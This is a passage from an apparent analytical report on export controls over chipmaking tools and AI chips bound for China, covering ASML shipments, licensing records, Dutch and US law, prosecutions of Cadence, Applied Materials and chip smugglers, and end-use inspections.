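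Journalists have gone further than the committee in naming ASML's customers. In December 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) reported on five shipments that ASML had made in 2024, which it had found in export data. The recipients were:

- the 24th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), which does research for radar systems and satellites
- the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy, which works on quantum sensing, a technology that Dutch military intelligence had warned about
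- GTA Semiconductor, a chipmaker that belongs to the state electronics group CEC
- SiEn (Qingdao)
- SMBC, a subsidiary of SMIC.

The evidence of military end-use is strongest for the 24th Institute. CETC is an important supplier to the Chinese army, and the institute itself does military research, so identifying it as a military end-user doesn't require tracing chips through other companies. The evidence is weaker for the three chipmakers because Nieuwsuur could not establish which products their chips ended up in. The Chinese government does call CEC a military-industrial group, and the US government links SiEn and SMBC to deliveries to the armed forces, according to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*.

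The institute received a part for adjusting a chipmaking machine, and Nieuwsuur's experts considered the part crucial. Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist at the Dutch research institute Leiden Asia Center, objected in *ASML deserved better* that the programme never said which parts ASML had delivered or for which systems. Without those details, outsiders can't judge whether the recipient could easily have bought the same part from another supplier.

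In answers published by Nieuwsuur (2025), ASML said the items were older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. The company would not discuss customers. It said a supplier cannot judge for itself whether a Chinese chipmaker should come under export controls, because governments are responsible for national security.

The Dutch foreign ministry told Nieuwsuur that deliveries to the Chinese defence industry were undesirable, but would not comment on individual companies. It also said that it leaves some lithography parts uncontrolled, even ones a machine needs in order to work, because buyers can easily get them elsewhere. ASML had left the judgement to the government, but the government had no application to judge because the part needed no licence, and neither was obliged to ask why a military research institute wanted it.

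The quantum academy's shipment is harder to interpret. Nieuwsuur told the ministry that the academy had received a DUV machine and that the ministry must therefore have approved a licence. The ministry declined to answer. However, Dutch controls cover only certain DUV machines, so an older one would not have needed a licence. ASML's description of the shipments also mentions only parts and materials.

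### Older machines and newer chips

ASML told Nieuwsuur that the machines it sells to Chinese chipmakers are old technology that cannot make the most advanced chips. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that the machines can make chips advanced enough to matter. In 2022, SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips made by multipatterning, and it is now developing a 5 nm process. The paper cites estimates that the 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of the chips may work.

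Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, or 70% of the 129 that ASML shipped worldwide. Most were probably from the NXT:1980 series. They calculate that if Chinese fabs used all 90 machines for 7 nm chips, the fabs could start processing several million wafers.

That looks about right as a ceiling. If one machine makes 1.4 million exposures a year and a wafer needs 40 of them, as in the missile-guidance example, 90 machines could process 3.15 million wafers a year. SMIC's 7 nm production, at 20,000 wafers a month, would need only about seven such machines. Even if SMIC did all of that work on machines bought in 2024, more than 80 would be left over. Some may be idle until other equipment arrives, and many are presumably making older chips, as their buyers said they would.

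So the number of machines is a much better guide to what China's fabs could make if nothing else held them back than to what they do make. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves name memory and chip packaging as further bottlenecks. ASML also told the House committee that making 3–5 nm chips on even its best DUV machines would require advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the yield would probably be too low to make economic sense.

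A fab whose machines really make only older chips may also have military customers. The House committee points out that weapons makers still use these chips widely, partly because they can be cheaper and more durable.

### One company, two kinds of production line

China could buy so many machines because the NXT:1980i is suitable for making older chips as well as advanced ones, and BIS required a licence only for sending it to an advanced fab, such as the SMIC plant with 7 nm lines. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two newer models fell to zero because of export restrictions.

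BIS chose this arrangement because it wanted to restrict advanced chips without disrupting the supply of older ones used in cars and household appliances. Most of the world's logic chip capacity is still for older chips. SMIC makes both kinds, so suppliers can sell to it at one address but not at another.

The licensing records show how this worked in practice. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below, and judged everything else case by case. Two toolmakers gave the committee their applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates from 2021 to 2024:

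| | First toolmaker | Second toolmaker | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 110 | 39 | 149 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 | 45 |
| Still pending | 32 | 9 | 41 |
| All applications | 196 | 66 | 262 |

BIS approved 57% of the applications, or 85% of those it either approved or denied. The data don't identify the items, but the committee thinks they were very likely not advanced equipment. BIS had restricted SMIC because of its links to China's military-industrial complex, but then licensed equipment for SMIC based on which chips the equipment could make. An officer who approved a tool for 28 nm chips had not necessarily concluded that those chips would go to civilians.

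The policy works only if the two kinds of production stay apart. Suppose a company has two buildings on one site, an old one that makes 28 nm chips for cars and a new one that makes 7 nm processors. It buys two NXT:1980i machines for the old building. The new building could benefit in several ways:

- The company could move a machine, though ASML's service engineers would probably notice.
- It could carry half-finished wafers from the new building to the old one, expose them there and carry them back. The machine would stay where ASML installed it. BIS's red flag about bridges and tunnels between buildings addresses this risk.
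- It could order spare parts for the old building and fit them to an identical machine in the new one.
- Its own technicians could watch ASML's engineers repair a machine in the old building, then do the same repair next door.

The committee says that Chinese fabs "could be diverting" the machines to advanced production, but it documents no cases. Sales records could hardly reveal such a diversion, because the sale to the old building would be genuine.

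Servicing is harder to tie to a particular fab than a machine is. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site, according to the American Enterprise Institute. US rules bar Americans from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, but they don't bar ASML's Dutch staff. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied several times for US licences that named SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China together as end-users. BIS had approved none of these applications when the committee saw the data. If BIS had approved them, some of the parts might have gone to a repair centre before anyone had decided which fab's machine needed them.

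### From a machine at SMIC to a chip in the armed forces

To get from "SMIC bought a lithography machine" to "the Chinese military received chips", one has to establish four things:

1. The machine is working at the fab that bought it.
2. The fab makes chips of a type that the armed forces can use.
3. One of its customers supplies the armed forces.
4. That customer put SMIC's chips into military equipment, rather than into its civilian products.

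The first two are well documented for SMIC. All five toolmakers count its Beijing company among their largest Chinese customers, and four of them also count other SMIC companies. SMIC makes older chips as well as China's most advanced logic chips, so it makes types that weapons need.

The third is less certain. SMIC makes chips for Huawei, and the committee says that SMIC has ties to the PLA. But it cites the Pentagon list for this, so it is repeating the Defense Department's conclusion without adding evidence. Nieuwsuur's case against SMBC also rests on the US government's view. Several documents can therefore make the same allegation without making it more likely to be true. As for the fourth, the sales data do not trace any chip from SMIC into a weapon.

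SMIC said in September 2020 that it had no relationship with the Chinese military and made chips only for civilian and commercial users.

The dispute is partly about two different claims: that some SMIC chips end up in Chinese military equipment, and that SMIC knowingly makes chips for military customers. The first is very likely true, given how much SMIC makes and how many standard chips pass through distributors before an arms maker buys them. SMIC denies the second, and its denial could be accurate even if the first claim is true. Export law covers both cases, but only if the toolmaker knows of the connection, which it can't learn from its own sales records.

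### What Dutch and Japanese law can block

Dutch exporters need a licence for equipment that is on the EU's list of dual-use goods or covered by the Netherlands' own rules for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government told parliament that the national rules have covered specific machines, parts, software and technology since September 2023. The foreign ministry considers the item, the end-user and the stated use, and refuses a licence if it sees a risk of undesirable use. It can also revoke a licence, as it partly did in late 2023 for two DUV models bound for China, according to DutchNews.nl.

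The ministry told Nieuwsuur that it had granted 740 dual-use licences for China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan in the five years to October 2025. It does not disclose how many it refused, so outsiders can't tell how often it blocks a sale because of the end-user. It also had 55 "global" licences in force for China, held by 41 companies. Each global licence covers a series of shipments. Some name no end-users and leave the exporter to do part of the screening, on condition that nothing goes to a military user.

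EU law can oblige an exporter to tell the authorities if it knows that an unlisted item is for a military end use, but only when the destination is under a legally binding arms embargo. The EU's embargo on China is a 1989 political declaration, which the ministry says doesn't qualify. An exporter to China must still report a suspected connection between an unlisted item and weapons of mass destruction, but not one with an ordinary radar or warship.

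The ministry can still require a licence for a particular transaction, and it says that companies often report suspected military use voluntarily. But if a company does not, the ministry may never learn of a sale it could have stopped. Dutch law would have allowed ASML to ship its part to the 24th Institute without telling anyone, even if ASML had been certain that the institute wanted it for military research.

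Japan also combines a list with powers over individual sales. After reportedly reaching an informal agreement with the United States and the Netherlands in January 2023, it extended its controls to more types of equipment connected with immersion lithography. For unlisted goods, its trade ministry can order an exporter to apply for a licence if it suspects they will help to make conventional weapons. The House committee describes Japanese and Dutch controls on the most advanced equipment as similar to the American ones, with some further restrictions on particular end-users. Neither country had completely banned its companies from selling tools and services to the firms on US lists.

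### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, that would press the allies to go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version earlier in 2026. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma (2026), the Dutch trade minister, told parliament in June that the draft started from a presumption of denial for China as a whole and could stop companies from servicing machines they had already delivered.

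On 8 December 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's warning that the bill was too broad and might have to wait until the new year. Later that day, both chambers released drafts of the annual defence bill that included the measure, according to Stan's *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (2026). The drafts would give allies 150 days to match US controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' tools. Servicing equipment in Chinese fabs would require a licence. Factories in China with non-Chinese owners would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years. A vote was possible that week.

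Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill. The Dutch government shares concerns about advanced chip technology but objects to American law applying to Dutch exports. It also insists on treating all countries alike and judging each application on its merits. The ministry must therefore work out what each Chinese fab will do with a machine, whereas the American bill would mostly require officials to know what the machine is and who owns the fab.

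## What prosecutions and chip teardowns show

A toolmaker's sales records identify only its direct customer. Investigators with subpoenas can read what the seller's staff wrote to the buyer and to each other, and laboratories can take a finished product apart to work out who made the silicon inside. Both kinds of evidence are much stronger than a registry entry or a signed statement, but they usually arrive years after the sale.

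### Cadence and the National University of Defense Technology

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing and testing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, as part of a $140 million resolution with the Justice Department and BIS. The true user of the tools in the case was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which reports to China's Central Military Commission.

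BIS put NUDT on the Entity List on 18 February 2015. The university had used American components to build the TianHe supercomputers, which BIS believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence made 56 unlawful exports to the university, worth $45.3 million, between the listing and September 2020. Twenty-two were hardware loans. The department's press release, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, gives the number of exports as at least 59.

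The orders came in the name of Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which had been a Cadence customer since at least 2002. Sales staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept using this existing name rather than opening a new account to get around the listing. New Matrix's recent founding was a warning sign, but a seller screening for new companies would not have flagged CSCC.

The plea agreement records in detail what staff knew:

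- On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to NUDT would now need licences.
- In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to write NUDT only in Chinese characters.
- In January 2016 a salesperson told an NUDT professor that future projects could continue under CSCC's name or any other.
- Technicians installed hardware on NUDT's campus, a military site with strict security rules. The addresses differed from those on CSCC's purchase orders.
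- In October 2019 a sales director told a colleague to recall a weekly email and send it again without its reference to the PLA.

The sales staff were therefore complicit, and some hid the connection from compliance staff. Commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of one salesperson's total pay in 2020. For three more senior people, the share was 0.47% to 1.44%, so money explains their behaviour less well.

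CSCC's ties to NUDT were poorly hidden. Cadence's customer database listed NUDT professors, with NUDT email addresses, as the contacts for CSCC. It gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which resembles 54 Deya Road, an address on NUDT's campus. But until 2019 Cadence had only one export control officer, and the compliance staff did not review the account until mid-2020, when BIS extended its military rule to Chinese end-users. They found no public record that CSCC existed, and they noticed the email addresses and the campus installations. Cadence ended the relationship that September.

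At Cadence, the 2020 rule's main effect was to make the company read its own files, which a count of licence applications would miss.

Cadence made a second mistake in late 2020, when it let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. Phytium passed the checks a careful seller would make. It signed a certificate that its products would not support military products and that it would keep organisations on the Entity List away from Cadence's tools. Cadence also confirmed that Phytium was a legally separate company, with addresses unconnected to NUDT.

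But Cadence had better evidence than the certificate. The head of CSCC, complaining to a Cadence executive about the suspension, had said that CSCC was "effectively" Phytium. Press reports had already said that Phytium supplied processors for the TianHe machines. When Cadence staff needed a contact at each company for an audit that December, the salesperson named the same NUDT professor for both. Cadence transferred software and designs to Phytium until February 2021 and put the company on hold on 31 March, eight days before Phytium's own Entity List restrictions took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) counts these transfers as two further violations.

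None of the tools named in the plea agreement was specific to GAA transistors. The agreement lists general export categories for design hardware, software and technology, and some items that BIS does not list individually. BIS began to control GAA design software only in 2022, almost two years after Cadence stopped selling to CSCC. The case shows that a Chinese military university obtained American chip-design tools, but it is not evidence about GAA technology.

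The plea agreement also doesn't identify the chips that NUDT designed. Some of the contracts concerned the physical layout of a chip and a machine for simulating hardware, so the university was evidently developing something. Because NUDT was on the Entity List, prosecutors didn't have to establish what that was. They had to show only that the exports needed a licence, that Cadence had none, and that Cadence acted knowingly and wilfully.

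The investigation was slow even though Cadence cooperated. BIS sent its first subpoena in February 2021, and a grand jury sent another in November 2023. Cadence handed over records it had collected outside China, but the Justice Department gave it only partial credit for cooperating, in part because it had not arranged interviews on its own initiative with certain staff in China who knew about the sales.

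### Applied Materials and SMIC

Everyone in the Applied Materials case knew who the buyer was. The American toolmaker sold SMIC ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how the silicon conducts electricity. On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied that many shipments to SMIC now needed a licence because of the risk of diversion to a military end use. The company's trade staff told senior executives the same day in an email headed "SMIC Now a Restricted Military End-User".

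According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), Applied supplied SMIC with equipment for 54 implanters without a licence between March 2021 and June 2022. It also attempted two other shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022. The equipment was worth about $126 million, and the company agreed to pay twice that, $252.5 million.

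Applied had previously sent the equipment from its factory in Gloucester, Massachusetts, directly to SMIC. Under a new process it called "dual-build", Applied partly built the equipment in Gloucester and sent it to South Korea with the remaining parts. Workers there finished and tested it before Applied shipped it to China. The trade staff believed that this work "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product, which US rules would cover only if it contained enough controlled American content. But substantial transformation is a customs-law test that the export regulations don't use.

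Applied's screening software blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees manually overrode the block whenever a shipment met their checklist for substantial transformation. A better list of military end-users would not have helped, because the software had already flagged SMIC and Applied thought it had found a lawful way to sell to it.

Applied Materials (2026) attributes the violations to its misunderstanding of the regulations, and BIS's order also treats the company's belief as a mistake. But the order shows why the mistake suited the company's commercial interests. Applied began discussing dual-build in spring 2020 because it expected military restrictions on customers such as SMIC. Losing the implanter business would have cost it $112–150 million a year, and its managers worried that foreign competitors would take over. It expanded the Korean operation while it waited for BIS to decide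 on its licence applications.

The order adds little about whether the PLA benefited. It repeats BIS's reasons for listing SMIC without giving the evidence for them. It says SMIC used the tools it bought from Applied to make chips for customers, but does not name those customers. The penalty would have been just as lawful if all of those chips had gone into civilian products.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

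BIS knew about SMIC from the start, but it learned who was using some of TSMC's chips only after a private laboratory took apart a Huawei product. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. The Japan Times reported in October 2024 that TechInsights, a chip analysis company, had taken apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, then widely considered China's most advanced AI chip, and found a TSMC chip inside. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing the result, and TSMC told the Commerce Department.

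An AI processor like the 910B is a package that contains several dies, the pieces of silicon that a fab cuts from a wafer. Finding out where a die came from takes several steps:

1. The laboratory opens the package and examines each die under a microscope.
2. It compares the dimensions and materials of the transistors and wiring with those of known manufacturing processes. Each manufacturer's process differs in small ways, which identifies the fab's owner.
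3. The manufacturer compares the layout of the die with the designs it has made. Each design needs its own masks, so a match identifies the order.
4. The order gives the name of the customer.

TechInsights could do the first two steps without anyone's permission, but the last two depended on TSMC, which had the design files. The matching orders came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying it, according to Chinascope's *RFI Chinese*, a summary of a French radio report.

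The teardown identified TSMC as the manufacturer and Huawei as the seller of the finished processor, and TSMC's files identified Sophgo as the direct customer. Neither shows how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei or who at Sophgo, if anyone, knew where they were going. To find out, an investigator would need Chinese invoices, shipping records or a witness.

TSMC appears to have been deceived, but it had an unusually good chance of noticing. It had made an earlier Ascend processor for Huawei until 2020, and a fab necessarily receives the full layout of every die it makes. If the new design resembled the old one, TSMC's engineers could have discovered this by comparing the two layouts before production. A company that sells finished AI chips can't make such a comparison, because every customer buys the same product.

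A teardown of one processor doesn't show how many others contain the same die. Notebookcheck reports that Huawei used a shell company to obtain enough TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips, but that figure must come from evidence other than teardowns. If that figure is right, it is more than three times the number of AI chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026, though an Ascend is slower than an H200.

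The date of a teardown can also mislead. TechInsights (2025) analysed a newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910C, in August 2025. According to Notebookcheck, specialists again found a TSMC die, and TSMC replied that it was the die from October 2024, not a newer one. Huawei was probably using up a stockpile. Someone who saw only the new product might have concluded that TSMC was still secretly supplying Huawei.

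None of this identifies a military end-user. Huawei sells to many kinds of customer, and nobody has publicly traced one of these dies to a military server. TechInsights could take apart a 910B because Huawei sells it commercially, but it could not buy a Chinese missile's guidance computer. If a government recovered such a missile, a teardown could prove that a particular company's chip had a military use, though the distributors in between would probably still be unknown.

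### Smuggled AI chips and servers

In both the Cadence and Applied cases, the government had to establish who received the goods to show that a crime or violation had occurred. Cadence's hardware and Applied's implanters were in the same export category, and Applied had shipped implanters to SMIC without a licence before September 2020 because none was required.

Advanced AI chips need a licence for any buyer in China, so a prosecutor who can prove that a defendant knowingly sent them there without one does not have to find out whether the buyer was military or civilian. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The published accounts give much more detail about how the chips travelled than about who wanted them.

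The first big convictions came from an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. They falsified the shipping papers, and wire transfers from China provided more than $50 million for the scheme.

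Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, whose alleged methods show how a seller could be deceived. According to the complaint against Gong, his associates bought chips through straw purchasers, who claimed the goods were for American customers or for countries where no licence was needed. Workers in US warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly agreed to tell the people inspecting the goods not to mention China. Any seller in this chain that checked its buyer would have found a company in the United States.

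Commerce Department agents stopped 32 of these chips in transit in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, according to the local news site Covering Katy. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $1 million, or 0.6% of the total in Hsu's case. The scheme continued for another three months, though agents may have let it run to collect evidence.

The Justice Department says, correctly, that H100s and H200s have both civilian and military applications, but it names no military user. The closest it comes to identifying a Chinese customer is mentioning an AI technology company in China whose employees allegedly conspired with Gong and Yuan. After a later policy change, exporters with a licence could lawfully send H200s to China.

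The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, its general manager in Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a man they called a "fixer" with conspiring to send China about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers allegedly went to Chinese buyers through an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, and that prosecutors had not accused Supermicro itself. The indictment also describes false documents and dummy servers meant to mislead inspectors (MCAC, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Liaw pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). On 8 December the Department of Justice announced a revised indictment (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding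 Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026), which names Liaw, Chang and Shuwei Shao (Combs, *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims*, 2026).

Two smaller cases follow a similar pattern. The Department of Justice accuses three people of conspiring, starting in May 2023, to ship servers to China through Thailand by naming Thai companies as the supposed buyers. In October 2026, agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, who is accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, those servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

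In these cases the smugglers removed China from the paperwork rather than making a Chinese military buyer look civilian, so the seller had no reason to ask about military-civil fusion. This supports BIS's decision in November 2026 to require licences for advanced chips going to several Southeast Asian countries. It also means the court papers usually trace the chips only as far as the Chinese border, which is where a search for military users would have to begin.

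### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

A seller and a government can suspect a customer for a long time without establishing who the users are, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with data centres full of Nvidia chips, shows. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the joint statement. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive.

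The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement came almost a year and a half after the visit and did not announce charges against Megaspeed or describe what the agents had found. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reported that on 8 December the Justice Department linked Megaspeed to the multibillion-dollar server case. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

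At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of something he had long denied. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after visits to Megaspeed's data centres gave the impression that the company did not want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes.

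In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that he had misled investors and the public with his earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang replied that he had not lied, because he had been stating his belief.

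Huang's sincerity would not settle the legal question, because export law counts awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge. Huang told senators that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The investigation was a good reason to ask Megaspeed harder questions, though it didn't prove diversion. Whether Nvidia did enough in those months depends on which checks it made and when. The joint statement does not accuse Nvidia of breaking any rule.

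Huang also said that Nvidia could not control how chips moved through the supply chain, and that it was learning about possible Megaspeed affiliates from news reports. He told senators that no company could stop smuggling on its own, and mentioned software that Nvidia had developed to detect it. His account is plausible for servers that several companies have resold. It is a weaker defence in Megaspeed's case, because Nvidia knew the company and had visited its data centres.

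Warren asked whether Nvidia's licence applications had accurately described the risk that the Chinese military would gain access to its chips. Huang defended the company's argument that the military was unlikely to depend on American technology. But a PLA laboratory that runs one experiment on Nvidia chips is a military end-user, even if it could have used Huawei's chips instead.

Neither Huang's written testimony nor the joint statement names a military user of Megaspeed's chips. If prosecutors prove that the chips went to China, they will have shown that Megaspeed or its partners broke the law, but may still not know what the chips computed.

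### Which cases come to light

The three cases that have reached a plea or settlement took very different amounts of time:

| Case | First violation | Last violation | Plea or settlement | Time from first violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cadence | 2015 | February 2021 | July 2025 | About 10 years |
| Applied Materials | November 2020 | July 2022 | February 2026 | About 5 years |
| Hsu and Hao Global | October 2024 | May 2025 | October 2025 | About 1 year |

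Hsu's case was probably faster because the goods passed through American warehouses and airports, where agents could seize them. In the Cadence case, the evidence was in emails, many of them in Chinese, and the tools were on a foreign military campus. A case like that can punish the seller and warn others, but it comes too late to recover the technology, since NUDT's staff had already downloaded the software.

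These are also only the detected cases, and nobody knows what share of the total they represent. The government's six investigations of large smuggling schemes would imply 12 schemes in total if it catches half of them, and 120 if it catches one in twenty. An increase in prosecutions may not reflect more smuggling, because BIS's newly hired enforcement officers would presumably have found more cases anyway.

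The detected cases are probably not typical either. Large schemes are easier to detect because they involve more shipments, payments and people who might talk. Sixteen H100s for a PLA laboratory would cost about $480,000 at $30,000 each, roughly one five-thousandth of the value in the Supermicro case. If the laboratory bought them from a single traveller who carried them in a suitcase, neither customs data nor Nvidia's accounts would show anything unusual.

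Careless schemes are also easier to find, so the known cases probably make evasion look clumsier than it is. Cadence's compliance staff recognised CSCC because its contacts used a military university's email addresses. If CSCC had rented an office in another city and registered its own email domain, the 2020 review might have cleared it, much as Cadence accepted Phytium a few weeks later.

American investigators also find most of their evidence where they have jurisdiction. They can seize a shipment in Atlanta and subpoena a company in California, but a Chinese cloud company that bought its chips lawfully and then rented them to a weapons institute might never appear in an American court, because all the witnesses and records could be in China.

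These cases are a poor basis for estimating the military share of diverted chips. Only the Cadence case involved an end-user that is indisputably part of the Chinese armed forces, NUDT, and BIS had identified it as a military user before the first unlawful sale. The AI chip prosecutions name no military recipient, but that is weak evidence that there were none, because the prosecutors could win without looking for one.

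## What on-site inspections can establish

American prosecutors work mostly from records and witnesses in the United States, but many of the people who know what a chip is for are in China. In an end-use check, officials visit the customer's premises to see who has the goods and what they are doing with them. Officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to make these visits in China, and they see the site only on the day they visit.

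### From request to report

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs pre-licence checks before shipment to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications after delivery to find out whether the goods arrived and how the buyer is using them. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. Only 54 of them came before shipment, so the other 1,786 could reveal a problem only after the goods had left.

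Suppose BIS has licensed the sale of 2,000 H200s to Heron Computing, the invented company in Beijing, and now wants to check on them. An audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026), divides the process into five steps:

1. A specialist at BIS chooses the shipment after looking through shipping records, licences and intelligence reports, and submits the choice for approval.
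2. The specialist notifies the Chinese government, and an officer arranges a date through the US embassy.
3. The officer visits Heron, asks to see the chips and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the results and recommends a rating. A supervisor makes the final decision.
5. If the rating is bad, the specialist puts Heron on an internal watch list and either opens an investigative lead or nominates Heron for the Unverified List, a public list of companies that BIS could not check.

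A "favourable" rating means Heron is using the chips as the licence requires. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as missing chips. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company or because Heron kept a room locked. About 25% of checks worldwide are rated unfavourable or unverified, according to a BIS official cited in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024).

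BIS export control officers at embassies and consulates carry out about 88% of the checks. For countries no officer covers, BIS sends pairs of agents who usually do 25 to 30 checks in a week. That is at least five per working day, which leaves little time to study how a customer uses a complicated machine.

American agents have no police powers in China. They may not conduct investigations during a check abroad, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), a study by the US Congress's audit agency. At that time, Hong Kong and Russia let American officials visit companies without telling the government first, but China required them to follow protocols and limited the number of visits each year.

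China's Commerce Ministry arranges the on-site inspections. It also issues the End-User Statement that some US licence applications must include, according to the International Trade Administration. The ministry therefore vouches for a buyer before the sale and later has a say in whether US officials can check that statement.

### Two diversions in the 1990s

In 1994 the Commerce Department allowed the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas to sell machine tools to a Chinese state aviation company. The buyer said they were for a new centre in Beijing that would make parts for civilian airliners. The centre never opened, and six of the tools went to a factory in Nanchang that made military aircraft and missiles. McDonnell Douglas discovered this in 1995 and told the department.

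A government inspector could have found the same thing by comparing the address on the licence with the tools' location. But an inspector who went to Beijing before the sale would have learned little, because the factory was still only planned and there was no building to visit.

In the other case, American officials traced a Sun Microsystems computer in 1997 to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which Cadence later supplied. A Hong Kong dealer had sold the computer for use at a civilian scientific institute. China eventually let it go back to the United States, but the university would still have the results of any calculations it had already run.

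Both diversions were discovered because equipment was in the wrong city. If the machine tools had stayed in Beijing and been used to make missile parts there, someone would have had to recognise the parts to detect the misuse.

### The 2004 understanding

When the US and China reached an understanding on end-use checks in April 2004, FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks* noted that BIS had complained for years that China did not cooperate. Kenneth Juster, then the head of BIS, and a Chinese vice-minister exchanged letters that set out procedures for visits, but the text is classified. That October, Juster said that the teams were visiting on schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions, according to USINFO (2004), a US government information service.

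China had a commercial reason to agree to inspections, since a Chinese company that passed one could expect to buy more American equipment. In a joint statement published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the two countries' commerce ministries called full implementation of the understanding on inspections essential to strengthening high-technology trade.

The limits of the understanding became clear when the Commerce Department tried to build on it. In 2007 the department began allowing selected Chinese companies, including three chipmakers, to receive certain goods without individual licences if they accepted on-site reviews. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that the department had no agreement with China for these reviews and was trying to use the 2004 understanding as a stopgap. GAO recommended suspending the programme for China until the two sides had an agreement. The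 department disagreed and said the understanding already covered all inspections related to export controls.

By October 2022, China had not allowed an end-use check for more than two years, BIS official Kevin Kurland said in testimony reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). China's strict pandemic rules were in force for much of that period and may explain some of the delay, but BIS concluded that it needed a way to put pressure on Beijing.

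### Sixty days, then sixty more

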